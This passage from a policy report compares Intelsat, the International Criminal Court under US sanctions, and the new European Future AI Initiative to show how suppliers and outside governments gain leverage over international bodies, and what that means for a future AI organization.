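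In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. French officials did not at first treat this as a rejection. A cable from the American embassy in Paris, attached to the memorandum, reported that the head of the French space agency personally thought the answer good. A foreign ministry official also welcomed it, but regretted that it seemed to rule out regular government traffic. But Symphonie's directors took the offer to mean that the United States would not launch an operational successor, and decided to stay with the European rocket.

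The United States then tried to make that rocket unnecessary. In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, offered Europe launches for any peaceful purpose, even for satellites that competed with American interests. In return, Europe would have to contribute substantially to the next American space programme. The Americans wanted it to pay at least 10% of the cost of developing the Space Shuttle, about $1 billion over ten years. Théo Lefèvre, the chief European negotiator, pointed out that this was roughly what a European launcher would cost.

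Comsat objected to the offer, and the State Department narrowed it. The United States had at first been willing to launch a European system unless two-thirds of Intelsat's Assembly found against it. In January 1971, Johnson told Comsat's president that the United States would now require two-thirds to vote in favour (Johnson, 1971, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*). If all 77 members voted, opponents would have needed 52 votes to stop a launch under the original offer, but only 26 under the new reading. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that a proposal would win two-thirds if the United States opposed it as harmful to Intelsat.

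In a covering memorandum, Johnson mentioned using "the language which you passed to my office yesterday" with slight revisions, which suggests that Comsat helped write the government's answer to its own complaint. Comsat was then Intelsat's manager and largest member, and was also lobbying its government to block the launch of satellites that would compete with Intelsat's.

Later in 1971 the United States dropped the link to the Space Shuttle but kept the two-thirds condition. Europa II failed in November 1971 and European governments cancelled it in April 1973, so Symphonie's builders had to return to NASA. American rockets launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975 under an agreement of June 1974, which the State Department published as *Launching of French-German Symphonie communications satellites* (1974). The contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use,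 according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

The United States had protected Intelsat from Symphonie, but European governments had already agreed in July 1973 to build a new rocket, Ariane. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that they would never have done so if the United States had sold the Symphonie launches without conditions. He probably gives the conditions too much weight. France had long wanted a European rocket, whatever NASA offered. Britain thought American rockets were cheaper, and West Germany was losing interest after Europa II. Both accepted Ariane in a bargain that also gave West Germany the leading role in a laboratory for the Space Shuttle and Britain a maritime communications satellite. But because of the American conditions, France could point out that none of its partners could be sure of launching a commercial satellite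 without a European rocket, and they found this hard to answer.

A supplier that exploits its leverage gives customers a reason to seek alternatives, and NASA officials warned of this from 1966 onward. But Ariane first flew in 1979, eleven years after NASA's answer on Symphonie. If the United States expected to lose its monopoly anyway, using it for a decade may have been worth the resentment.

### What changed by 2001

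| Input | Main supplier in the late 1960s | Position by 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Members, with Comsat paying more than half | Members in proportion to use, until privatization |
| Satellites | American manufacturers | Still American for Intelsat 902 |
| Launches | NASA | Ariane available as an alternative |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat's own management since 1979 |
| Access to callers | National telephone bodies | Similar bodies, but with rival satellites and cables to choose from |

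Intelsat 902, launched in 2001, was the nineteenth Intelsat satellite to use an Ariane rocket, according to a launch kit from Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches. An American manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, built the satellite in California. One satellite can't represent a whole fleet, but this one shows that Intelsat could stop depending on American rockets and still buy an American satellite. Depending on American manufacturers was also less dangerous than it had been in 1965, because bidders from other countries could compete for the contract.

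Intelsat lost some protection when the launch monopoly ended. As long as only the United States could launch large communications satellites for Western countries, Intelsat's members could hardly leave it for a rival of their own. Ariane gave both Intelsat and its members a second source of launches. Eutelsat, a European regional system, launched its first satellite in 1983. American companies applied to compete with Intelsat that year, and President Reagan permitted the competition in 1984. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable provided another route for calls in 1988.

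Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced down prices on busy routes between rich countries, Intelsat also had to cut them for poor countries, which had fewer alternatives and would otherwise have paid much more. The countries with the most traffic had less and less reason to support this system. The White House memorandum of 1968 had correctly predicted which countries would first want an alternative. The end of the Cold War also removed much of the American government's original motive for supporting Intelsat. Members moved five satellites to a new competitor in 1998 and privatized Intelsat in 2001.

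Owning the network changed the balance of influence among the members more than it freed Intelsat from them. The United States lost its majority and its veto, Europe gained contracts and the right to have separate systems, and small states gained a vote in the Assembly. But members' representatives on the board still set the charges, approved the contracts and appointed the director general. Because the members were also Intelsat's customers, they had more power over its future than it had over theirs. The big disputes were between members, and there is little sign that the staff pursued aims of their own. Intelsat worked well despite this dependence. It reached global coverage in 1969, within five years of its founding, and kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade.

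### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI body could likewise own its models and data centres while others made the chips, and its members could be its main customers. In that case, revenue from AI services would free it from its members only if it could keep the surplus and also sell to non-members. Intelsat's history also shows the risk of letting one member's company manage the system and evaluate the bids, because the other members may take years to build a staff that can check the company's work.

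Forethought points out several differences between Intelsat and AI. The American government controlled all the launchers Intelsat could use, whereas private companies own almost all the chips used for AI. The United States needed no ally's technology to build satellites, but today it depends on manufacturers in Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips. Its allies might therefore get better terms than Europe did in 1964, though they might take longer to agree. AI also has greater military value than communications satellites, which would make governments less willing to share it.

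AI models also differ from satellites in that they can be copied. A member that left Intelsat could not take a satellite with it, but a member or contractor that obtained a copy of an AI model could run it without the organization if it had enough compute. An AI body might therefore lose its monopoly much faster than Intelsat did.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest where the technology could do the organization's own work. A frontier AI system could do part of the work of evaluating bids and designing the next system, which a satellite could not, so an AI body might need a manager like Comsat for months rather than fifteen years. Its dependence on physical supplies would be much harder to shorten. Even though Ariane's engineers chose simple, familiar technology, Europe needed six years to get from the decision to build the rocket to its first flight.

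## The International Criminal Court: enforcement, software and the host state

The United States dominated Intelsat as its largest member. It has never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), yet by late 2026 it had put the court's access to banks in doubt. The court opened in The Hague in 2002 under a treaty called the Rome Statute, and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its 125 member states each have one vote in the Assembly of States Parties, which elects the 18 judges and the prosecutor and approves the budget.

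### Two suspects in the spring of 2025

The court has no police. Its judges can issue a warrant, but a suspect who does not surrender comes to trial only if a government arrests them.

On 11 March 2025 Philippine police arrested the country's former president, Rodrigo Duterte, at Manila's airport on an International Criminal Court warrant for killings in his campaign against drugs. They put him on a plane to The Hague the same day. The Philippines had left the court in 2019, but the judges held that they could still try crimes from its years as a member. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had long said that his government would not help the court, but he changed course after his alliance with the Duterte family collapsed.

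Three weeks later the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, flew to Budapest. The court had sought his arrest since November 2024 for alleged war crimes in Gaza, and Hungary, as a member, had a legal duty to detain him. Viktor Orbán's government received him with military honours and announced that Hungary would leave the court. In July the judges found that Hungary had broken its obligations and referred the matter to the Assembly, which can criticize members but cannot fine them.

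A former member delivered a suspect, and a current member let one go. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but the two governments' interests explain these outcomes better than membership does. Only the government with the suspect on its territory can make the arrest. The court can wait, however, because its warrants do not expire and another government could then arrest a suspect who travels. An AI body that ordered a company to stop training a dangerous model would also need a government to enforce the order, but it could not wait years for a more willing one.

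### How American sanctions reach The Hague

President Trump signed an executive order on 6 February 2025 that authorized sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first target. By the end of the year the list included eleven judges and prosecutors, as well as outside groups such as the Palestinian human rights organization Al-Haq. In August 2026 the US Treasury added a trial lawyer and the court's president, Tomoko Akane. On 9 October it added the court itself, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026).

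Sanctions freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid American people and companies to provide services to it. Violators risk up to 20 years in prison. Comiteau (2026) reports in *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* that targets also face visa restrictions and that one judge lost the use of all her American credit cards. With the court itself on the list, the prohibition covers services to an organization with more than 900 staff, including payments, software and travel.

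Most of the companies that serve the court are not American, but the sanctions affect them too. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher, explained why in the Asser Institute's *What US sanctions against the ICC mean for international justice* (2026). The United States claims authority over any transaction in dollars, and many payments are briefly converted into dollars when a bank exchanges one currency for another. Companies that provide material support to a sanctions target may also be sanctioned themselves. Many banks therefore obey American sanctions even where no law requires them to, which lawyers call overcompliance.

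Suppose a Dutch bank earns €200,000 a year from the court's accounts. It estimates that keeping them carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing its American business, which is worth €1 billion. The expected loss is €1 million a year, five times the income, so the bank closes the accounts even if no US official asks it to.

A software firm or an insurer can reach the same decision by similar reasoning. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reports in *Америка бьет по Европе* that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions. It did so in September 2026, before the court itself was on the sanctions list.

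The court is also losing information from human rights groups, which pass on leads and help it find witnesses. Comiteau reported that the Dutch investigative platform Investico and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung surveyed 100 non-profit organizations and found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court. Some of these were not under sanctions. One German group said it could not put all its other work at risk.

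In resource dependence theory, many alternative suppliers protect an organization. The court could choose among dozens of European banks and software firms, but nearly all of them need access to the American market or financial system. They can therefore all withdraw for the same reason without consulting one another.

### The prosecutor's email

The first public alarm came in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that nothing the company did had involved "the cessation of services to the ICC", according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a 2026 article on the news site Justice Info.

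For later developments, this report relies only on an Indonesian blog, Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Dari Kotak Surel Jaksa ICC ke Desktop NixOS* (2026). According to the blog, a Microsoft employee told the British Parliament that the court itself had switched off the account. Microsoft then asked to correct this testimony, and the Dutch press reported the company as saying that the sanctions required Khan's access to end. Smith's statement could still be accurate, since Microsoft could stop serving Khan and continue serving the court. In either version, the account closed because of American sanctions.

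Khan's mailbox was a small part of what the court bought from American companies. Since 2022 the prosecutor's office had been building a new evidence system with help from Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture, partly funded by the European Union. Investigators search and analyse documents with software from Relativity, a Chicago company, and store evidence with eVault, made by a company in Boston. The five-year Relativity contract cost $2.5 million. That is $500,000 a year, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of the court's 2025 budget of about €195 million, though lawyers may use the software every day. According to the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), a court official estimated that over 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025.

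Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar, or chief administrator, in 2013, told Justice Info that the nationality of suppliers was not yet a topic of discussion at the time. He also said that the members' policy of zero budget growth had harmed the court's efficiency and computer security.

### From Microsoft to openDesk

On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a package from ZenDiS, a company the German government set up in 2022. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), a Dutch report based on the Financial Times. The court had also made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance and paid salaries months in advance. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor herself under sanctions, called these preparations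 a "buffer".

Prepaid salaries lengthen H, the time until a cut-off does serious damage. The move to openDesk reduces R, the time needed to find a replacement, because the court has already done the work. The court completed the move less than eleven months after announcing it, but almost twenty months after the first sanctions. The court has said little about its suppliers or what the change cost. openDesk is open-source software that anyone may copy and run, so the main expenses were probably hosting, moving files and retraining staff.

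The court now depends on a German state company for its everyday software. This dependence is mild, because if Germany withdrew its support, the court could keep running the code and pay someone else to maintain it, which Microsoft's customers cannot do. Germany is also a member of the court with a duty to cooperate, though Friedrich Merz said shortly before he became chancellor that he would find a way for Netanyahu to visit without being arrested.

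Open-source software still needs servers, and the companies that rent them out may fear sanctions, as ProcoliX did. openDesk handles letters, email and shared files, so it does not replace the evidence system. The Relativity contract ends in 2027 if it runs its full term. In October 2026, Sexton thought complete separation from American suppliers was nearly impossible.

Banking is the more urgent problem. The Atlantic Council's *Could the EU 'blocking statute' protect the ICC from US sanctions?* (February 2025) warned that Dutch banks might stop serving the court. Amnesty International USA (December 2026) said that the court faced "the imminent prospect" of losing basic banking services, and asked the EU to give the court access to the European Central Bank, which, as a public bank, would have no American business to lose.

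### The 180-day licence

When the United States put the court on the list, it also issued four licences that exempt some dealings from the ban. One allows the activities needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until about 7 April 2027. The others cover information technology, the pension plan and people in the court's detention. The technology licence lets American software firms keep serving the court for now, but as the Asser Institute notes, the United States can revoke any of the licences at any time.

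The State Department said the 180 days would give the court's members time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to Xinhua. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the campaign would continue "piece by piece, until Americans are threatened no longer" (AFP, 2026, *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*). This is a better attempt at leverage than the American exit from the WHO, because the court's members have a deadline and a general idea of what would satisfy the United States, whereas the WHO could not have averted the exit by complying.

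The member states' public response has been cautious. The Assembly's Bureau, a committee of 21 that acts for the members between sessions, regretted the sanctions and called for them to be revoked immediately. Jimenez Martinez (2026), a legal scholar, criticised the Assembly in *Regret Is Not a Defence*. On 30 November, Anderson (2026) wrote in *US sanctions* that the court was in "survival mode".

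Lawyers and campaigners want the European Commission to use the EU's Blocking Statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to obey the foreign sanctions it lists. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) urged the Commission to do so before the licence expires, and the Coalition for the International Criminal Court (2026) made the same request in an open letter. Sexton doubts that the statute would work as intended, because most companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to the American financial system.

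The example of the imaginary bank shows when he would be right. If the bank puts the risk at one in a thousand, it expects a net loss of €800,000 a year from keeping the court's accounts, so it would keep them only if closing them were certain to bring a larger annual fine. Now that the court itself is under sanctions, the bank might put the risk at one in a hundred, and the fine would have to exceed €9.8 million a year. The statute might therefore persuade a local caterer with no American business, but it would probably not persuade a large bank.

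### What the Netherlands could obstruct

As the host state, the Netherlands provides police protection, visas for witnesses and lawyers, passage from the airport for suspects, and a detention centre inside a Dutch prison complex. A 2007 agreement requires it to let the court work without interference. A hostile Dutch government could still delay a witness's visa until after the hearing, leave the judges without guards, or refuse to let a suspect land.

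A host state can keep officials from attending an international body's meetings in person. In August 2025, the United States denied visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and other officials before the UN General Assembly in New York. Its agreement with the UN requires it to admit delegates, but it cited national security, and Abbas had to speak by video.

The court could not easily move to another host state. The Rome Statute sets its seat at The Hague, so a permanent move would require a treaty amendment as well as a new building. The Statute does allow the judges to sit elsewhere when they think it desirable, which might let a single trial continue.

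There is no sign that the Netherlands wants to use this leverage, but it can offer the court only limited protection. Dutch ministers told parliament in December 2025 that they were talking to service providers to prevent overcompliance. However, the foreign ministry told Investico that it had "no special responsibility as a host country" to protect the human rights groups that help the court. The Dutch government also depends on American software. *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the government is testing its own alternative to Microsoft's software, with a first release expected at the end of 2027. That would be more than eight months after the 180-day licence runs out.

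Founders of an AI body would therefore need to consider whether a host state was friendly and how much pressure it could withstand. A host that imported its chips and cloud services from one country might be unable to protect the body from that country's government.

### Judges as trustees

The members themselves have put much less pressure on the judges, as Karen Alter's work would suggest. In *Agents or Trustees?* (2008), she described international judges as trustees, whom states choose for their professional reputation and authorize to use their own judgement on behalf of someone else. A trustee who followed instructions would be useless to governments, because they want a court whose rulings others will accept.

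Alter argued in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* that states get little or no leverage over international courts from the tools that principal–agent theory gives them, such as appointing judges, controlling the budget and rewriting the mandate. One piece of evidence was Erik Voeten's study of 5,010 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. A country won by a single vote with its own judge in the majority in only 31 of them, and after allowing for other influences, Voeten found 11 in which that judge had probably saved the country from losing. Members also struggle to reverse a ruling together, since some of them usually like it.

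The ICC's rules make such control even harder. Its judges serve nine years and cannot be re-elected, so no government can reward a judge with a second term.

| Change | What the Rome Statute requires | Number needed with 125 members |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prosecutor | A majority of all members | 63 |
| Remove a judge | Two-thirds of the other judges, then two-thirds of members | 12 judges, then 84 members |
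| Narrow the court's jurisdiction | Adoption by two-thirds of members if they cannot agree by consensus, then ratification by seven-eighths | 84, then 110 |

If the United States wanted an amendment exempting citizens of non-member states, 16 members could block it by not ratifying. This protects the judges, but it also keeps members from quickly giving the United States what it wants, even if most of them are willing. They have other ways to reduce the risk to Americans. In the 2000s the United States persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court. The UN Security Council can also suspend a case for a year at a time if no permanent member vetoes it.

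The judges' formal independence has survived the sanctions so far. In July 2025 they refused Israel's request to withdraw the arrest warrants. In December they rejected an Israeli appeal in the same investigation, and the United States then sanctioned two of the judges who had voted to reject it. Luz Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge already under sanctions, said, "I will continue my work", according to Common Dreams' *ICC Judges 'Wiped Out Economically and Socially' by US Sanctions*.

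The sanctions have still affected the court's work. Benjamin Thorne of the University of Reading told Justice Info that the prosecutor's office slowed down in the first months because staff did not know what they were allowed to do. The sanctions may also have affected decisions that outsiders cannot see, since a prosecutor who decides not to seek a warrant leaves no ruling to study.

A decision from 2021 shows how hard this is to judge. In 2020 the first Trump administration had sanctioned Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, over an investigation in Afghanistan that included American forces. President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. That September Khan announced he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the rest of the investigation lower priority, citing limited resources and the gravity of those groups' crimes. These reasons are plausible, but the United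 States had also wanted this result.

### A non-member with leverage

Alter concluded that being one of a court's principals gives a state no special power over it. The US sanctions show that a state can have great power over a court even if it is not a principal. The United States has no vote in the Assembly and owes the court no dues. It does not own Microsoft or any Dutch bank, but it can decide whom they may serve, or make them afraid to serve the court. Pfeffer and Salancik called this kind of control discretion over a resource, and it was enough to change the court's software, its banking arrangements and the timing of its salaries.

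Delegation research can partly explain this. Hawkins and colleagues allowed for such third parties, and the United States is pressing both the agent (the court) and its principals (the member states) by damaging the court while offering the members a way to stop the damage. But a study that began with the members' votes, appointments and budget powers would have found a well-protected court and missed its main weakness.

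So far the United States has been more able to hurt the court than to direct it. Each round of sanctions also gives the court, and governments such as the Dutch, another reason to stop buying from American companies, much as NASA's conditions on launching the Symphonie satellites gave Europe a reason to build the Ariane rocket.

The Court's experience suggests that leaving a powerful state out of an AI body's treaty would not stop that state from interfering with the body. Nine companies signed the Paris Declaration although the American government did not, but the American companies among them would have to obey if that government forbade them to serve the body. With a capable AI system, the body might write replacements for office and evidence software in weeks instead of months, but it would still need a bank willing to pay its staff and a chip maker free to sell to it.

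## The European Future AI Initiative: who supplies a joint AI laboratory

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. So far it has plans and promises of support but no results, and its laboratory has yet to open. Its founders can therefore trace their suppliers before signing contracts, whereas the International Criminal Court found out how far American sanctions could reach its suppliers only after it had signed.

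### What the founders announced

EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory for open research, according to the French president's office in its official statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). It will take on projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need more computing power and engineering than universities have. The founders want to keep AI researchers in Europe and to produce discoveries that European start-ups can use.

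They also want to go beyond large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives models of the physical world as an example. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that an earlier plan also included AI agents. EFAI might therefore do important research without controlling frontier AI.

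EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which three or more EU states can set up with the Commission's approval. Under EU law, an assembly of the consortium's members adopts its budget and appoints its director. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto activities that receive money from EU programmes it manages. The seven states will therefore be a collective principal. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, had recommended a Joint Undertaking for a larger European laboratory. The EU is a member of any Joint Undertaking, so the Commission would have had a vote. EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

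Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch an earlier version, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in the first quarter of 2026, according to CFG.

### Cash from companies, computing time from states

Press accounts differ on who is paying. Le Fil IA, a French site written by AI agents, reported that the seven countries would pool more than €1 billion and 100 million GPU hours a year. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. The official statement also puts the first phase at more than €1 billion, but it attributes €800 million to private partners, who will pay over five years. These partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip maker. Libnanews' *Intelligence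 artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) also reports the €800 million as private money. The states plan to contribute the computing hours.

If the €800 million counts towards the €1 billion, as seems likely, companies are supplying most of the cash. But the computing time may be worth more. A hundred million chip-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. At an assumed price of €2 an hour, renting this time would cost EFAI €200 million a year, while its private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year. The states therefore have more leverage than their share of the cash suggests.

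EFAI's GPU hours will come from public supercomputers. The EU and the host countries buy the largest of these together through EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, and share the computing time. In December 2025 a project to build open European language models announced that it had received over 10 million GPU hours on four of these machines (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). EFAI expects about ten times that amount every year. Three of the machines are in Finland, Italy and Germany, which are founders of EFAI, and the fourth is in Spain, which is not. The German one, Jupiter, has about 24,000 chips, so EFAI would need the equivalent of nearly half its computing time, which other scientists also want.

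A founder that hosts a supercomputer could use it to regain influence after losing a vote. If Germany supplied 50 million of the hours and the assembly outvoted it on what EFAI should study, Germany could offer fewer hours the next time the states renewed their commitments.

AMD's position resembles Comsat's at Intelsat in one respect, because AMD helps pay for the laboratory and also sells equipment it may use. Most AI researchers write software for chips from Nvidia, AMD's larger rival. AMD would benefit if EFAI developed new methods that ran well on AMD chips, and it could encourage this by providing free hardware and engineers, without asking for a vote.

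### Too small to compete on size

The EU has a much larger plan for AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the Commission opened bidding for up to seven, according to BRF Nachrichten's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*. Nearly €10 billion in public funding is available, and the bidders include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. When the Commission first proposed gigafactories in 2025, it planned for about 100,000 advanced chips in each. EFAI's hours would take up about 11% of one site of that size.

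American companies spend far more. Google's parent, Alphabet, made capital investments of about $91 billion in 2025, mostly in servers and data centres, and at the start of 2026 it planned to roughly double that. Not all of this is for AI, but even the 2025 figure comes to $250 million a day, more than EFAI's private partners will give in a year. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AMD, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were donating $2.4 billion, largely in AI credits, to a US government research programme. That is about twice the starting budget of EFAI, which AMD is also supporting.

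People who want Europe to build leading AI systems have asked for far more money than EFAI will get. CFG estimated that a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. Jakob Uszkoreit, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, put the cost of a European AI at €50 billion, according to *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026). EFAI could still matter if it found a method that needed much less computing power. In Emerson's terms, Europe would then want less of what the chip makers control. But EFAI intends to practise open science, so American companies could use the same method with far more chips.

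Open research also leaves EFAI with little to sell. Unless it earns money another way, it will need new commitments from companies or governments when the first five years end.

### The chip supply chain

The computers EFAI will use depend on a handful of companies in four places.

| Stage | Leading company | Home | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Well over half of the AI computing power sold; other American companies design most of the rest |
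| Fast memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | The largest maker; with Samsung, also South Korean, it supplies most of the market |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced AI chips |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | The only maker of the most advanced machines |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and TSMC needs them to make the best chips. The company that makes these machines has the strongest monopoly in the supply chain, and it is based in one of EFAI's founding countries.

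A government gains leverage from such a company by requiring export licences, to which it can attach conditions. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

American controls also cover some goods made abroad with American software or equipment. In 2020 the United States applied such a rule to the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although neither company is American. After using up its stocks, Huawei did not release another phone with an advanced chip of its own design until August 2023. A Chinese factory made that chip, using a process several years behind TSMC's best. Finding a replacement therefore took about three years, even though Huawei was rich, had strong government support and accepted a less advanced chip.

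In January 2025 the Biden administration also issued a rule that capped AI chip exports to most countries. It exempted 18 allies and partners, including five of EFAI's founders (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) but not the other two, Poland and Luxembourg. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May, two days before companies had to start complying. Had the rule remained, the five exempt founders could have bought chips more freely than Poland and Luxembourg, and might have had less reason to join them in objecting.

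ASML gives the Netherlands some bargaining power in a long trade dispute, but it would do little to protect a laboratory that needed a chip delivery next month. The Dutch government has shown that it can withhold ASML's machines by never letting the company ship its most advanced ones to China. But it adopted that policy under American pressure, and the United States can restrict these machines too, because ASML builds their light source in California. A Dutch embargo would also hurt TSMC before it hurt any American chip designer, and Europe's own AI chips come from TSMC's factories.

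### American chips in European buildings

LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer on order for Finland, shows why critics doubt that such projects make Europe independent. EuroHPC awarded Bull a €387.8 million contract for it (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). Bull belongs to the French state, and the cooling and the network between the chips will also be European, but the chips will come from AMD (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). The four supercomputers that OpenEuroLLM used also run on AMD or Nvidia chips.

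Buying from both AMD and Nvidia gives Europe some protection against high prices or late deliveries from either company, but not against an American export ban, which would apply to both. The gigafactories would have the same weakness and would make Europe more dependent on American companies, because seven sites with 100,000 chips each would need sixty times as many chips as EFAI.

The criticism is right about where the chips come from, but it leaves out how long Europe could keep working without new ones. A laboratory that uses a European public supercomputer can keep going after an export ban because the chips are already installed, whereas one that rents chips from an American cloud company can lose them within minutes if the company closes its account.

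Some chips would fail, and the operator might be unable to replace them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, which is much too pessimistic, Meta would have lost about 9% of them in a year. At that rate, a supercomputer without spare parts would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years. The operator would also have to do without software updates and fix problems without the manufacturer's help.

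Three years might be enough to negotiate an end to an export ban, but not to build a European replacement for Nvidia and TSMC. EFAI could test many new ideas in small models, so old chips would suit its plans better than they would suit a race to build the most capable system.

The best argument for partial independence is that even if EFAI never produced a leading model, it could train people who know how such models work and could judge what American suppliers offer. CFG supported the earlier version of the initiative partly because Europe needed secure access to frontier AI and control over it. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts, calls on Europe to "build agency", which does not require making every component in Europe.

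European ownership would protect the laboratory much less if future chips needed regular permission to run. In 2025 members of the US Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Checking a chip's location does not switch it off, and Nvidia has said that its chips have no "kill switches". But if the United States required chips to stop working without a renewed licence, it could shut down a European supercomputer within days.

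### Electricity and researchers

EFAI will need far less electricity than a gigafactory. If each of its 11,400 chips draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, they will use about 17 megawatts. At an assumed price of €100 per megawatt-hour, that costs €15 million a year, less than a tenth of what the computing time is worth. The supercomputers' operators already have grid connections and will presumably pay the bills, so EFAI is unlikely to negotiate with power companies itself.

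With machines in several countries, EFAI could move small experiments elsewhere after a power cut, provided another operator had spare computing time. It could not easily split a large training run between Finland and Italy, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. In parts of the Netherlands, companies planning new sites already face long waits for a grid connection.

No government or company controls the supply of researchers, so nobody can cut it off at once, but rival employers can outbid EFAI. If EFAI employed 500 people at an average cost of €300,000 a year, it would spend €150 million, almost all the money its private partners have promised. The best researchers can earn many times €300,000 a year at American companies. EFAI will also face a competitor in Europe. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, has started a company in Paris that, like EFAI, works on models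 of the physical world.

EFAI can offer researchers freedom to publish and several years of guaranteed computing time, which many companies do not. The computing time is therefore important for recruitment as well as research. If the states cut it, some researchers would probably leave before the money ran out.

### Who could stop the laboratory first

The periods in this table are estimates based on EFAI's plans and the examples above. H is the time until serious damage, and R is the time until a replacement.

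| Input | Who could withhold it | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The grid operator or government at each site | Hours | Days or weeks if another site has room; years for a new site |
| Public computing time | The host states and EuroHPC | Days | Months, if someone pays about €200 million a year |
| Private money | Schwarz Digits, AMD and other partners | Months, depending on reserves | Perhaps a year |
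| Researchers | The researchers, if rivals outbid EFAI | Months | Months for most posts; years for a leading team |
| New AI chips | The US government, or a break in supply from Taiwan | Years, while installed chips last | Three years at the very least |
| Lithography machines | The Dutch and US governments | Years, through a shortage of new chips | Unknown, since no other company makes them |

The founding states could therefore stop EFAI's work much sooner than the United States could. They may have little reason to, since they created the laboratory and want its results. A change of government in one host state is a more plausible danger than a joint decision to close the laboratory.

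A private funder would be the easiest supplier for EFAI to replace. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, eight European companies separately pledged at the same summit to work together on AI projects, so other possible donors exist. Losing AMD's money would be more serious if the US government had ordered AMD to withdraw, because the same order could also stop the company's chips and technical support.

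American leverage over chips will also grow as the host states' supercomputers age, because a state with a new machine can wait years for its next delivery. The Finnish and Italian machines both date from 2022, and supercomputers often last only five to seven years, so both countries will probably need new chips during the five years for which EFAI's founders have promised computing time. The United States could then press the host governments over their next purchase without making any demand of the laboratory itself.

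## Proposed AGI projects: what states would supply and how long their leverage would last

EFAI's founders need American chips, but the United States needs little from EFAI. An American-led project to build AGI would be different, because several US allies make things needed to produce advanced chips. No such project exists, so the claims below about how members' leverage would change over time are inferred from published proposals, research on foreign investment and the older organizations.

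### Intelsat for AGI

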